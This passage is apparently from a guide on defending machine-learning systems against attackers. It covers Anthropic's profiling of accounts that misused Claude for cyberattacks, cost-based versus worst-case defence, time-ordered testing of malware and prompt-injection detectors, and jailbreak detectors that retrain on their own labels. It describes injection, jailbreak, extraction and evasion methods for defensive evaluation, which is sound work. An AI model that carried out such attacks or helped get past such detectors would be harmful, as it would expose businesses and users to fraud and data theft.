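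Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat profile of the person or group, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second.

If the accounts were split roughly evenly between the two halves, this increase is far too large to be chance. But Guru and colleagues say better detection may have contributed to it. The retailer could correct for such an effect because it knew its detector's recall, whereas Anthropic's post gives no recall figures. Readers also can't check the post's claim that the number of attackers using AI is growing, because it gives neither the number of accounts in each half nor the number of Claude users.

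The techniques changed less than the scores. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves. Searches for user accounts on a victim's system, which usually happen after a break-in, became 8.9% more common, and the development of attack tools became 12% less common. This is consistent with attackers having moved from preparing attacks to carrying them out. These figures depend on which accounts Anthropic caught.

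A ranking by frequency would have put malware development near the top, since 560 of the 832 accounts (67%) used the model for it. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for *lateral movement*, getting from one computer to others on the same network, but they had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker. Part of the difference may come from the score itself, which they say gives the most weight to techniques such as lateral movement.

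Counting the techniques each attacker used would also have missed the most dangerous group in the data, which ran the largely autonomous espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The group received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts. It stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out successive stages of the attack by itself. ATT&CK has no entry for this behaviour, so a profile that used only ATT&CK's categories would have omitted it.

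### Adding or multiplying

Guru and colleagues add the components of their score instead of multiplying them. The usual formula for cyber risk multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so the result is zero if any of them is zero. In their example, an inexperienced user accidentally creates a program that could spread from computer to computer. Multiplication would give a risk of zero because the user has no harmful intent, although Anthropic would want to know about the program. Multiplication would also give zero for someone who has deliberately built working malware but has no known victim yet.

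Addition therefore suits a list of cases for staff to investigate. As Guru and colleagues point out, it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. It can also go badly wrong in a budget. Suppose the retailer gave each attack 1 to 10 points for frequency, success rate and loss per success:

| | Frequency | Success rate | Loss per success | Sum | Expected loss a quarter (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
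| Model extraction | 1 | 8 | 10 | 19 | 72,000 |
| Jailbreak | 10 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 1,800 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 25,000 |

Jailbreaks would rank above injections, although injections cost the retailer almost 14 times as much. To decide what to spend money on, the team should multiply the frequency of each type of attack by its cost per incident.

After the study, Anthropic updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk attackers and expanded its probes (detectors that usually read a model's internal activity) to cover the warning signs the study found. It's also developing signals for attacks in which the model chains steps together by itself.

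Anthropic now blocks, in real time, prohibited requests to its most capable models, such as requests for help with ransomware or mass data theft. Security professionals can apply to a verification programme to keep using the models for work that could serve either attack or defence. Guru and colleagues say their findings shaped these safeguards but don't report whether misuse fell afterwards, so the study shows only that a profile can change a company's priorities.

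### The case for defending against what attackers do

Researchers disagree about how much weight attackers' observed behaviour deserves. Much research on attacks against machine learning assumes an attacker who knows the model's parameters and can compute *gradients*, which show how to change an input so that the model's error rises fastest. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers usually have cheaper options and that a threat model must include costs for both sides.

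The argument starts from the premise that no defence stops an attacker with unlimited resources, so a defence should aim to make attacks cost more than they bring in. A defender should therefore estimate what an attacker would gain and spend, use this to judge how likely the attack is, multiply that likelihood by the damage the attack would do, and compare the result with the cost of a countermeasure. An attack that would do great damage may not be worth defending against if nobody has a good reason to carry it out.

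Apruzzese and colleagues support this with a study of a commercial phishing detector that works from images of web pages. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and flagged 9,174 as uncertain. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might have been designed to fool the detector. The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). Sixteen pages left out the company's name. None of these tricks requires gradients, and phishers have used similar ones against text-reading software for decades.

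Real systems also contain more than one model. To post spam on Facebook, an attacker has to get past checks for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, and suspicious activity before a model classifies the content. Blocked attackers usually can't tell which check stopped them. Fooling the content model in a laboratory therefore shows little about whether the whole attack would work.

The effort an attack takes can be hard to measure, though. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a competition in which contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors. The winning team of two needed only 320 queries but took 42 days, while a contestant working alone needed 608 queries and finished on day 12. Researchers often measure effort by the number of queries, but most criminals would probably prefer the second attack.

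A defence can also cost more than the attacks it prevents. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, show this for *robust* models, which developers train to withstand deliberately altered inputs. Such models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the normal model, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $r$ the cost of an error caused by an attack divided by the cost of an ordinary error. If every attack fools the normal model, and the robust model is no worse on attacks than on ordinary inputs, the robust model is worth having only if it loses less accuracy than

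$$z = \frac{r p A}{1 - p + r p}.$$

This follows from their first equation (their simplified version is missing a factor of $z$). If the non-robust model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks, and an attack costs the same as an ordinary error, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. The table also covers the retailer's second-quarter rate of jailbreak attempts and the case where an attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error.

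| Share of inputs that are attacks | Acceptable loss of accuracy, equal costs | Acceptable loss of accuracy, attack errors cost 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 points | 48 points |
| 150 per million | 0.014 points | 1.4 points |

At 150 attacks per million inputs and equal costs, almost any loss of accuracy makes the robust model not worth deploying, even before counting its much higher training costs. This is the strongest argument for using a profile, because the right decision can depend on the use rate. The cost ratio matters just as much. Raff and colleagues give the example of fraudulent loans, where an honest borrower may return the money but a criminal may already have moved it abroad.

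Raff and colleagues also looked at eight cases that researchers or MITRE had presented as real-world attacks. They think cheaper measures would have worked in most of them. For instance, fraudsters in China used stolen photos and deepfakes to get past face recognition at a tax office and obtained \$77 million. Raff and colleagues recommend in-person registration and a cryptographic key instead of a better face recognition model. They consider robust models most useful when attackers have already stolen the model or its data, or when the company ships the model to users who can take it apart.

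### The case for defending against the worst case

The opposing argument is that records can't include attacks that haven't happened yet, such as image spam before 2005. Biggio and Roli advise simulating attacks before deployment to fill this gap. Records also contain the fewest attacks of the kinds that still take too much effort, and these can quickly become practical once AI agents can do the work.

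Records also tend to miss the attacks that work best. Apruzzese and colleagues chose their 100 phishing pages from those the detector had flagged as uncertain. If an attacker had used gradients to make the detector confidently accept a page as harmless, that page wouldn't have been in the sample. The finding that attackers use simple tricks may still be right, but the sample would look much the same if a few attackers also used sophisticated ones successfully. Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't be certain that no attacker used gradients, since it's extremely difficult to tell from a page how someone made it.

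Later papers that repeat an earlier claim can make the evidence for it look stronger than it is. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, write that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection. They cite Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so their statement doesn't count as a second observation.

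Judgements about what attackers will want can also go out of date. In 2023 Raff and colleagues considered model theft through queries unrealistic, because building a model would be easier than stealing one and a thief would always lag behind the original. They kept this assessment in the version published in 2025. If Anthropic's 2026 accusations about the copying of Claude are even partly true, copying an expensive model was well worth the effort, even though the copy lagged slightly behind. A retailer that had followed the earlier assessment would have ruled out account linking without calculating whether it was worthwhile.

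Another argument is that a defence that holds against a very strong attacker should also hold against weaker ones. elShehaby and Matrawy use it to justify testing against an attacker with full knowledge of the model, although they consider such an attacker highly unrealistic. They tested about 2,200 configurations of an intrusion detector. A small network with 30 input features did better against gradient attacks than much larger networks trained to resist them. At the largest alteration they tested, attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time against the small network and over 50% of the time against the larger ones. The small network was also faster to train and detected ordinary attacks almost perfectly.

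elShehaby and Matrawy attribute part of this protection to gradient masking, which means that the network gives the attack algorithm little information about how to change the input. Inputs that fool the network may still exist, and an attacker who searches differently may find them. Testing against three standard gradient attacks therefore does not test the worst case, even if the simulated attacker knows everything about the model.

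Worst-case tests also cover only the alterations their designers thought to include. A detector that withstands every tiny change to a logo's pixels could still fail when a phishing page leaves out the logo, as 13 of the 100 pages did. Testing against the worst case in the wrong set can therefore lead to less protection than testing against a list of what attackers did last month.

Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues show in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (2009) that learning from past attacks doesn't require optimistic assumptions about the attacker. In their mathematical model, the attacker knows the defender's whole strategy and needn't act rationally. A defender who learns from all past attacks, without overreacting to the latest one, can still compete with the best fixed defence chosen in advance. This defender also copes better than a fixed defence with uncertainty about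 what attackers want or know.

This is the best theoretical support for using a profile, but a defender can't learn from attacks that nobody notices. Competing with the best fixed defence over a long series of attacks is also little help to a company that the first attack would bankrupt.

### Which decisions suit which rule

The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers should study attackers with perfect knowledge, and say only that companies can reasonably deal with more common threats first. Raff and colleagues recommend robust models for some governments, banks and suppliers of widely used models. They also expect that attacking models will eventually become the easiest option if companies improve only their other defences. The right choice for a company depends on how large a single loss could be, whether the company would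 notice it, and whether it could change the defence afterwards.

| Decision | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which of several affordable defences to build first | Profile | A mistake costs a few weeks, and new counts will reveal it |
| Whether to accept lower accuracy in exchange for robustness | Profile, with a high and a low estimate of the attack rate | The answer depends on the rate and on the cost of an attack |
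| How much money the assistant can pay out without approval | Worst case | One new method could cause a very large loss |
| How to protect a model in a device that nobody will update | Worst case | The defence has to hold against methods that don't exist yet |
| Which of two equally good and equally expensive designs to use | Worst case | Extra protection is free |
| Whether to look for attacks that leave no trace in the logs | Worst case | A count of zero may mean only that nobody noticed |
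| Whether to remove an old defence | Both | Attackers may have given up a method only because the defence works |

The limit on payments shows why a profile isn't enough on its own. The retailer's sum uses a loss of \$5,000 per successful injection. But if someone found an instruction that worked every time and used it 1,000 times over a weekend, before staff noticed, the loss would be \$5 million. Even if the chance of this is 1% a year, the expected loss is \$50,000 a year, and the profile would contain no examples of it. A rule that the assistant can't pay more than \$20,000 a day in total without approval would limit the damage whatever method the attacker used.

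For attacks that leave no trace in the logs, Raff and colleagues recommend that staff check a random sample of the model's decisions, which gives an upper limit on how common attacks could be. This works well only for common attacks. If staff check $n$ random requests and find no attack, they can be 95% confident that the true share is below about $3/n$. After 3,000 checks the limit is still 1,000 attacks per million requests, 40 times the retailer's estimated rate of injections. To rule out another 25 unnoticed injections per million, staff would have to check 120,000 requests without finding one. It would take much less work to check every refund above \$1,000, where a successful injection does most of its damage.

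The retailer should therefore start with the daily limit, which takes an afternoon to set up and doesn't depend on any forecast. Refund confirmation comes next, followed by account linking. The jailbreak filter can wait until jailbreaks become more common or yield much larger refunds. At 450 attempts a quarter, the average loss from a successful jailbreak would have to rise from \$200 to about \$280 for the filter to repay its cost within a year.

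## Testing defences against later attacks

The retailer's ranking of defences assumed that refund confirmation would stop 80% of the losses from injections. A figure like that has to come from a test, and the most common kind of test overestimates how well a defence will work in use.

Suppose the retailer is considering a new injection detector. It has pooled its logs with those of other shops and now has 1,000 confirmed, dated injections from July 2025 to June 2026.

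### Why a random split flatters a defence

The usual procedure is to shuffle the data, train the detector on 80% of it and test it on the rest. Suppose attackers began to use one of the methods, fake refund policies hidden in product reviews, in April 2026. After shuffling, about 80% of the examples of this method are in the training set, so the detector will probably recognise the others. A detector in use on 1 April could not have been trained on any of them. A random split therefore measures how well the detector recognises attacks similar to those in its training data.

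Malware researchers have measured how much difference testing on later attacks makes. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) points out that training on one variant may be enough for a detector to recognise many others in the test set. Many published results came from *cross-validation*, which divides shuffled data into, say, ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine, so nearly every family appears in both the training and test data.

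### The rules of a time-ordered test

Pendlebury and colleagues collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. They trained detectors on the 2014 apps and tested them month by month on the rest, following three rules:

- *Time order*: every app in the training set is older than every app in the test set.
- *Same period for both classes*: the harmless and malicious apps in each month's test come from that month. Otherwise the detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones. The retailer would make this mistake if it combined last year's injections with this month's harmless pages.
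- *Realistic balance*: the share of malware in the test set matches the share in the real world, which they put at about 10% for Android.

The balance matters because of how researchers score detectors. The usual score, $F_1$, combines recall $R$ with precision $P$, the share of alarms that are correct:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, it raises 80 correct alarms and 45 false ones, and $F_1$ is 0.71. If 900 are malicious, it raises 720 correct alarms and 5 false ones, and $F_1$ is 0.89, although the detector is the same.

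The effect can hide a complete failure. MaMaDroid, a detector that models which functions in an app call which others, scored 0.32 in the realistic time-ordered test. On the same dates, but with 90% malware in both the training and test sets, it scored 0.96, compared with the 0.95 it would have scored by flagging every app.

Injections are far rarer than malware, at about 25 per million requests, so the retailer can hardly build a test set with a realistic proportion of them. It should report recall and the false alarm rate separately, since neither depends on that proportion.

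To summarise a whole test period, Pendlebury and colleagues use the *area under time* (AUT). If $f_k$ is the score in month $k$ and the test lasts $N$ months, then

$$\text{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \frac{f_k + f_{k+1}}{2}.$$

A detector with perfect scores throughout has an AUT of 1. The table shows the $F_1$ results, including those from the extended *TESSERACT* study by Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), which used 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. DREBIN adds up weights for an app's permissions, function calls and similar features, and DeepDrebin feeds the same features to a neural network.

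| Study | Detector | Time-ordered test period | Cross-validation | Time-ordered test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendlebury and colleagues | DREBIN | 2015–2016 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Pendlebury and colleagues | MaMaDroid | 2015–2016 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Kan and colleagues | DREBIN | 2015–2018 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Kan and colleagues | DeepDrebin | 2015–2018 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The test period can also change which detector looks best. The neural network beat DREBIN in the two-year test, scoring 0.64, but lost to it in the four-year test. The two studies used different samples of apps, so the longer period may not be the only reason.

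### What a correct split leaves open

How steep the decline is depends heavily on the data. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, built a large dated collection of Android apps for studying it, and Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, found a clear decline on another. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, followed ten detectors for 30 months. All ten got worse on the main collection, even with monthly updates. When the researchers ran some of the detectors on three other collections, the decline was mild on one and absent on two.

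In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) compared two collections of apps that cover the same years and follow all three rules. Five detectors consistently scored higher on one than on the other. The collections differ in where the apps came from, how many antivirus programs had to flag an app before it counted as malware, and what the dates mean. The collection with the lower scores has the same number of apps and covers the same period as the one Kan and colleagues used, so the steep fall in the table may partly reflect the choice of apps.

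Apps are hard to date reliably. Attackers can easily change the date stored in an app's code, and Android's development tools have removed it by default since 2016. Researchers also commonly use the date someone first submitted the app to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. For malware published on Google Play in 2023, these dates tracked the real upload dates no better than random later dates did. Chow and colleagues recommend using the upload date recorded by the app market. Pendlebury and colleagues had used the date in the code, although they checked it against VirusTotal for 25,000 apps and found no mismatch.

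The three rules don't account for when each label became available. In the spam filter's profile, hidden text returned on 2 March and staff noticed it on 9 March. If a detector was trained on those messages on 5 March, they would have been labelled as ordinary mail. A strict test therefore includes an attack in the training set only if the defender had detected it by the training date. Antivirus labels can take about a year to settle, so the malware tests probably gave detectors somewhat better labels than anyone had at the time.

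### Does age make a detector easier to evade?

A detector that gets less accurate with age might also become easier to fool on purpose. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (May 2026), by researchers at Birzeit University and the University of Central Florida, tested this on Android apps from 2008 to 2020.

The data come from KronoDroid, a collection of timestamped apps. One part contains 78,137 apps that ran on real phones, and the other contains 63,991 that ran on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. A little over half of the first part and a little under half of the second are malware. The researchers used 166 static features, which record the permissions an app requests and the kinds of message it handles, and 288 dynamic features, which count its requests to the operating system while it runs. They assigned each app to the year of its last update.

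They trained seven types of model, including random forests and several neural networks, and compared three main arrangements:

- *Same year*: train and test on different apps from one year.
- *Cross-year*: train on one year, then test on other years without updating the model.
- *Expanding window*: train on all data up to a given year, then test on later data.

Two other arrangements served as controls. One used a smaller sample drawn from all the past data, to separate the effect of older data from that of more data. The other used only the latest three years of data.

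For the attacks, the researchers trained a simple stand-in model, worked out which small changes to apps would mislead it, and tested the altered apps on the seven real models. The main attack, FGSM, uses the stand-in's gradients to choose its changes. It could change up to nine static features, and each count by at most one. *Attack success* is the share of correctly classified apps that a model misclassifies after the attack.

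| Data and features | Training data | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, static | One year | 86.1% | 59.6% | 18.2% |
| Phone, static | Expanding window | 87.4% | 61.5% | 23.6% |
| Emulator, static | One year | 80.7% | 49.8% | 22.2% |
| Emulator, static | Expanding window | 82.7% | 56.3% | 25.6% |
| Phone, dynamic | One year | 78.2% | 77.3% | 0.2% |
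| Phone, dynamic | Expanding window | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.6% |
| Emulator, dynamic | One year | 74.3% | 72.8% | 0.3% |
| Emulator, dynamic | Expanding window | 60.5% | 57.2% | 3.1% |

The models became less accurate as the gap between training and test years grew. Accuracy under attack also fell, and the size of this fall correlated with the size of the gap, with coefficients between 0.56 and 0.76. The researchers conclude that age is associated with lower robustness.

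This evidence is weaker than it looks, because accuracy under attack also counts apps the model already misclassified before the attack. With dynamic features, accuracy under attack was 17 to 18 points lower in the cross-year tests than in the same-year tests. But the attack changed only 0.2% to 0.3% of correct answers, so nearly all of that drop must be the ordinary decline in accuracy across years, which happens without any attack.

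Attack success is the better measure of how easy a model is to evade. For static features, the median ratio of cross-year to same-year attack success was 1.00 on phones and 1.02 on the emulator, so a typical model became no easier to evade as it aged, even though it became less accurate. Attack success with static features did rise for some models, mainly those trained on the earliest years.

The results for the expanding window are harder to interpret because the paper describes this kind of retraining as reducing attack success, but its table shows higher attack success in all four comparisons. Accuracy with dynamic features was also lower, despite far more training data. The rows may not cover exactly the same runs, since the size-matched emulator samples contained 3,668 apps on average, compared with 2,220 in the single-year sets.

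Some figures are also inconsistent. A model that classifies 80.7% of apps correctly and loses 22.2% of those under attack should still classify at least 62.8% correctly, but the table gives 49.8%. This is probably because each figure summarises many models and years separately. The table is good enough for rough comparisons, but differences of a few percentage points mean little.

The study's malware is real, so the loss of accuracy reflects changes that actually happened and gives some evidence about real attackers. But harmless apps and Android itself also changed, and the study doesn't separate the effects of those changes from the effects of changes made by attackers.

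The evasion results support much weaker conclusions. The researchers altered lists of features without building the corresponding apps, so some of the altered apps might not install or might no longer be harmful. The simulated attacker used the same method for every year and learned nothing from the model under attack, whereas real malware authors can see which of their apps get caught. The study therefore can't show whether real malware authors found older detectors easier to evade, and it has no data after 2020.

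### Leaving out a whole method

Like the profile, a time-ordered test covers only methods that attackers have already used. To imitate a new method, the team removes every example of one existing method from the training data and tests the detector only on that method, then repeats this for each of the others. The lowest recall matters as much as the average because nobody knows which old method the next new one will resemble.

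The result depends on how the team groups attacks. If it leaves white text on a white background out of the training data but keeps text in a tiny font, the test is easy because the two tricks are so similar. Leaving out all hidden text makes the test harder and probably closer to facing a new kind of attack. The team should choose the groups before it sees any results.

Even with one attack method left out of training, the test is a little too easy, because the people who designed the detector knew about that method and may have chosen features that happen to catch it. If the detector uses a pretrained language model, that model may also have learned about the method from web articles. The same leak can spoil a time-ordered test, so the team should also check the date of the language model's training data.

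### An adaptive attacker

Neither of these tests includes anyone who reacts to the detector. For that, the team needs an adaptive attacker, played by people or software. The testers should preferably not be the people who built the detector. Like the threat model, the test report should state what the attacker knew, how many attempts were allowed and whether the detector's verdicts were visible.

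In recent adaptive evaluations, many language-model defences that did well against fixed sets of attacks stopped far fewer attacks when the attacker adapted to them.

An attack that was adaptive against an older defence isn't necessarily adaptive against a new one. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, present a system that detects people probing an image classifier with long series of similar pictures. It also checks whether the classifier's successive outputs are related in the way such probing produces. It caught every simulated attack sequence, with false alarms in at most 6% of cases, and withstood an adaptive attack called OARS. But OARS was published before the detector, so a complete test would also need an attacker who knows about the check on successive outputs and tries to defeat it.

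A mathematical guarantee can sometimes replace part of the test. Many malware detectors add up evidence, so attackers can outweigh malicious features by copying in code from harmless apps. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) presents MalSets, a detector whose malware score can't fall when someone adds features. An attacker who only adds code therefore can't make a detected app undetected, even with full knowledge of the model. In a 30-month time-ordered test, none of five families of attack evaded it. The guarantee doesn't cover removing or disguising code, which the researchers call feasible but leave out of their threat model, and it doesn't help with malware that the detector misses without any attack.

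### One detector, four results

Suppose the retailer runs all four tests on its new injection detector. For the adaptive test, it gives two outside testers 50 goals, such as getting a particular false refund policy past the detector, and allows 100 attempts at each. The detector succeeds on a goal only if it stops every attempt. All the figures are invented.

| Test | Caught or stopped | Result | What the result estimates |
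|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 190 of 200 | 95% | Recall on more attacks like those in the training data |
| Time-ordered: train up to March, test on April to June | 144 of 200 | 72% | Recall over a quarter without updates, if attackers change as much as they did last quarter |
| Left-out method: no hidden text in training | 60 of 200 | 30% | Recall on a new method before the first update |
| Adaptive attacker | 5 of 50 | 10% | Share of goals that a determined attacker with 100 attempts fails to reach |

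The retailer should base its budget on the 72% detection rate. With 125 injections expected next quarter, the detector would miss about 35. The random split would have led the retailer to expect about six misses.

The 72% recall combines results for older and new methods. Of the 200 injections from April to June, 140 used older methods, and the detector caught 126 of them (90%). The other 60 used the new trick with product reviews, and it caught 18 (30%). If no new method appears next quarter, recall could be close to 90%. If half of all injections use a new method, it would be about 60%.

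The 30% from the left-out method helps the retailer decide how quickly it has to respond to a new attack method. The adaptive result helps it decide on the daily refund limit, which has to hold even when the detector fails. With only 50 goals, the true figure could be between about 3% and 22%, but any value in that range would justify keeping the limit.

### Signs of a bad test

Near-duplicates can appear on both sides of the split date. Most web injections reuse a few templates, so a test set from April may consist largely of near-copies of the detector's March training data. The test should include these copies if the aim is to predict next quarter's recall, because attackers do reuse wording, but a claim about new attacks should exclude them. The team can report recall twice, once for all injections and once for those whose templates first appeared after the split date.

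Another warning sign is an alarm threshold chosen with later data. If the team tries ten thresholds on the April to June data and reports the best result, it has used information that nobody had on 31 March. Pendlebury and colleagues avoided this by adjusting their detectors on the last four months of the training year. Choosing between several detectors on the test data causes the same problem.

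An average can hide what happened in the last months. If one detector scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 over four months and another scores 0.7 every month, both have an AUT of 0.70, but only the second is still useful at the end. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* therefore also reports a trend, the median of the slopes between all pairs of months. That trend is a loss of 0.15 a month for the first detector and zero for the second.

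Monthly figures are only reliable with enough attacks, though. Pendlebury and colleagues aimed for at least 1,000 apps a month, of which about 100 were malware. On its own, the retailer logs about 20 injections a month, and catching 14 of 20 is compatible with a true recall anywhere from 46% to 88%. The retailer would do better to compare quarters or use the pooled data.

One split date isn't enough either. A detector may do well only because few new methods appeared soon after that date, which Chow and colleagues call "temporal luck". Repeating the test with several dates shows how much the result depends on the date chosen.

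Finally, a defence may seem to work only because the attack changed little or nothing. The May 2026 study also tried a second attack, SPSA, which had a success rate of zero in every setting because most or all of its changes disappeared when the researchers rounded the altered features to valid values. They noticed this by comparing the features before and after rounding, and they warn against reading the zeros as robustness. A simple precaution is to run each attack against an undefended system first, and to leave it out of the results if it fails there.

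## Updating defences and the profile

The retailer's new injection detector caught 90% of the injections that used older methods, but only 30% of those that used the new trick with product reviews. The next trick will probably get through about as easily at first, and the damage it does will then depend largely on how long the retailer takes to respond.

### The update cycle and its clock

A response has five steps: notice the new attack method, confirm it, change the defence, check that the changed defence still stops old attacks, and revise the profile. Recovery time starts when attackers first use the method, so the team should record when each step ends. Suppose the retailer tolerates a miss rate of 10%, and attackers start using a new kind of injection on 1 July.

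| Step | Finished on | Days taken |
|---|---|---|
| Notice: an employee questions a strange refund | 15 July | 14 |
| Confirm: staff reproduce the attack and find earlier cases in the logs | 18 July | 3 |
| Change the defence: staff label examples and retrain the detector | 25 July | 7 |
| Check old attacks: the new detector runs on stored examples of every known method | 27 July | 2 |
| Go live, with the miss rate back under 10% | 29 July | 2 |
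| Revise the profile | 30 July | Not part of recovery time |

Recovery took 28 days, including 14 before anyone noticed the attack. A team that measured recovery from when it learned of the attack, as continual adaptive robustness does, would report only 14 days and miss its longest delay.

The retailer needs the three days of confirmation because a strange refund may be an ordinary software fault, and because it needs the earlier cases as training examples. In the meantime, staff can approve every refund. This makes honest customers wait, but the attack stops making money on 15 July instead of 29 July.

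### What faster recovery is worth

Suppose 125 injections arrive in the 13 weeks from 1 July, spread evenly, with 65 using old methods and 60 using the new one. The detector catches 90% of those using old methods throughout. It catches 30% of those using the new method before the update and 90% afterwards. Of the injections it misses, 4% succeed, and each success costs the retailer \$5,000, so a missed injection costs \$200 on average.

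The team can either halve its recovery time to two weeks or buy a better detector that catches two percentage points more of everything.

| | Injections missed | Loss (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery in four weeks | 23.6 | 4,715 |
| Recovery in two weeks | 18.0 | 3,608 |
| Recovery in four weeks, recall two points higher | 21.1 | 4,215 |

Halving the recovery time prevents more than twice as much loss. If $a$ is the number of attempts a day by the new method, $d$ the number of days saved, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ the recall before and after the update, then

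$$\text{misses avoided} = a\,d\,(r_2 - r_1).$$

The advantage of updating sooner grows if attackers notice that the new method works. If they make ten attempts a day until the update, updating two weeks sooner would avoid 84 misses, while raising recall by two points would avoid fewer than ten.

If new methods are rare, however, the better detector avoids more misses than the faster response, because faster recovery helps only after a new method appears, while better recall helps every quarter. With one new method a year, the faster response avoids 5.5 misses a year and the better detector avoids 10. The retailer can check how often new methods appear from the first-seen dates in the profile.

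The easiest way to save two weeks here is to notice the attack sooner. If staff noticed the attack after three days by checking unusual refunds daily, and labelling and retraining took four days instead of seven, recovery would take 14 days.

### Retraining a detector on its own verdicts

Labelling is much of the work in an update, so it would help if a detector could label its own training data. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested this in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated February to December 2023.

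Most of the jailbreaks are simulated. JailbreakChat was a website where users posted jailbreak prompts and voted on them, and the Internet Archive had kept 188 snapshots of it. Piet and colleagues took 76 prompts from these snapshots and estimated each one's votes for every day. They counted a prompt as new on the day it gained the most votes and ignored everything before that. For each day, they drew ten prompts at random. On average, half the draws imitated novices, who pick a prompt in proportion to its total votes, and half imitated experienced users, who pick in proportion to how fast a prompt is gaining votes. This produced about 3,000 jailbreaks, each paired with its own harmful question.

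About 900 more came from the forum posts that Shen, Chen and colleagues had collected. Piet and colleagues relabelled these by hand because many of the posts marked as jailbreaks were role-play stories that work for only one purpose. The harmless requests are real conversations from WildChat, a public collection.

A detector trained on the first month and then left alone got steadily worse. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months. The self-updating version works like this:

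1. People label the first month of data, and the team trains a detector on it (a language model with 3 billion parameters).
2. The detector classifies the next week's requests.
3. The team adds these requests to the training data and treats the detector's verdicts as correct.
4. The team retrains the detector on everything so far, uses it for the following week, and repeats.

| Detector | Missed at 1% false alarms | Missed at 0.1% false alarms |
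|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The detector's own labels were as good as human ones. Piet and colleagues attribute this to jailbreaks changing slowly, so that the detector can recognise this week's by their similarity to last week's and, after retraining, can also detect whatever was new about them. In the last month of data, monthly retraining did as well as weekly.

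The method is fragile, though. This table shows what happened when the researchers economised, with the share of jailbreaks missed at 1% false alarms.

| Variation | Never retrained | Human labels | Own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week of labelled data at the start, weekly retraining | 2.0% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| The same, monthly retraining | 2.0% | 0.2% | 3.3% |
| The same, retraining every two months | 2.0% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
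| A month of labelled data, then only the half of each week's data that the detector was least sure of | 2.0% | Not tested | 2.2% |
| A model about a third of the size | 6.5% | 0.3% | 5.4% |
| Only the final layer retrained | 3.6% | 0.1% | 4.4% |

In five of the six rows, a detector retrained on its own labels did worse than one left unchanged. Each variation was run only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

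The main result also depends on how common jailbreaks are, and they make up 17% of this dataset. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector would wrongly flag about 20 harmless requests and correctly flag about 3,890 jailbreaks, so nearly all its "jailbreak" labels would be right. The retailer, however, expects 600 jailbreaks among 4 million requests. The same detector would flag 598 of them along with 4,000 harmless requests, so 87% of its "jailbreak" labels would be wrong, and retraining on those labels could teach it to block ordinary customers.

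The simulation also makes the task easier. Each of the 76 prompts appears about 39 times on average with only the harmful question changed, so the detector often receives wording it has already learned. Because JailbreakChat apparently stopped updating after May 2023, many of the later changes in the simulated part are probably old prompts becoming more or less popular.

Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it. The people who wrote these prompts were trying to get past ChatGPT's training and never saw a result from this detector. The slow drift that makes self-labelling work therefore comes from attackers who weren't responding to the detector.

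Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on traffic from 2025 or 2026, although suitable data now exist for injections. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds test pages around 32,187 injections that a deployed browsing assistant encountered between September 2025 and September 2026. Each injection is dated, so a team could train on the first months and test on the rest, but the published results don't compare older with newer attacks. The collection includes only pages flagged by an existing classifier or one of 25 text patterns. Injections that both missed are absent, so even a test split by date would probably understate how many attacks a defence misses.

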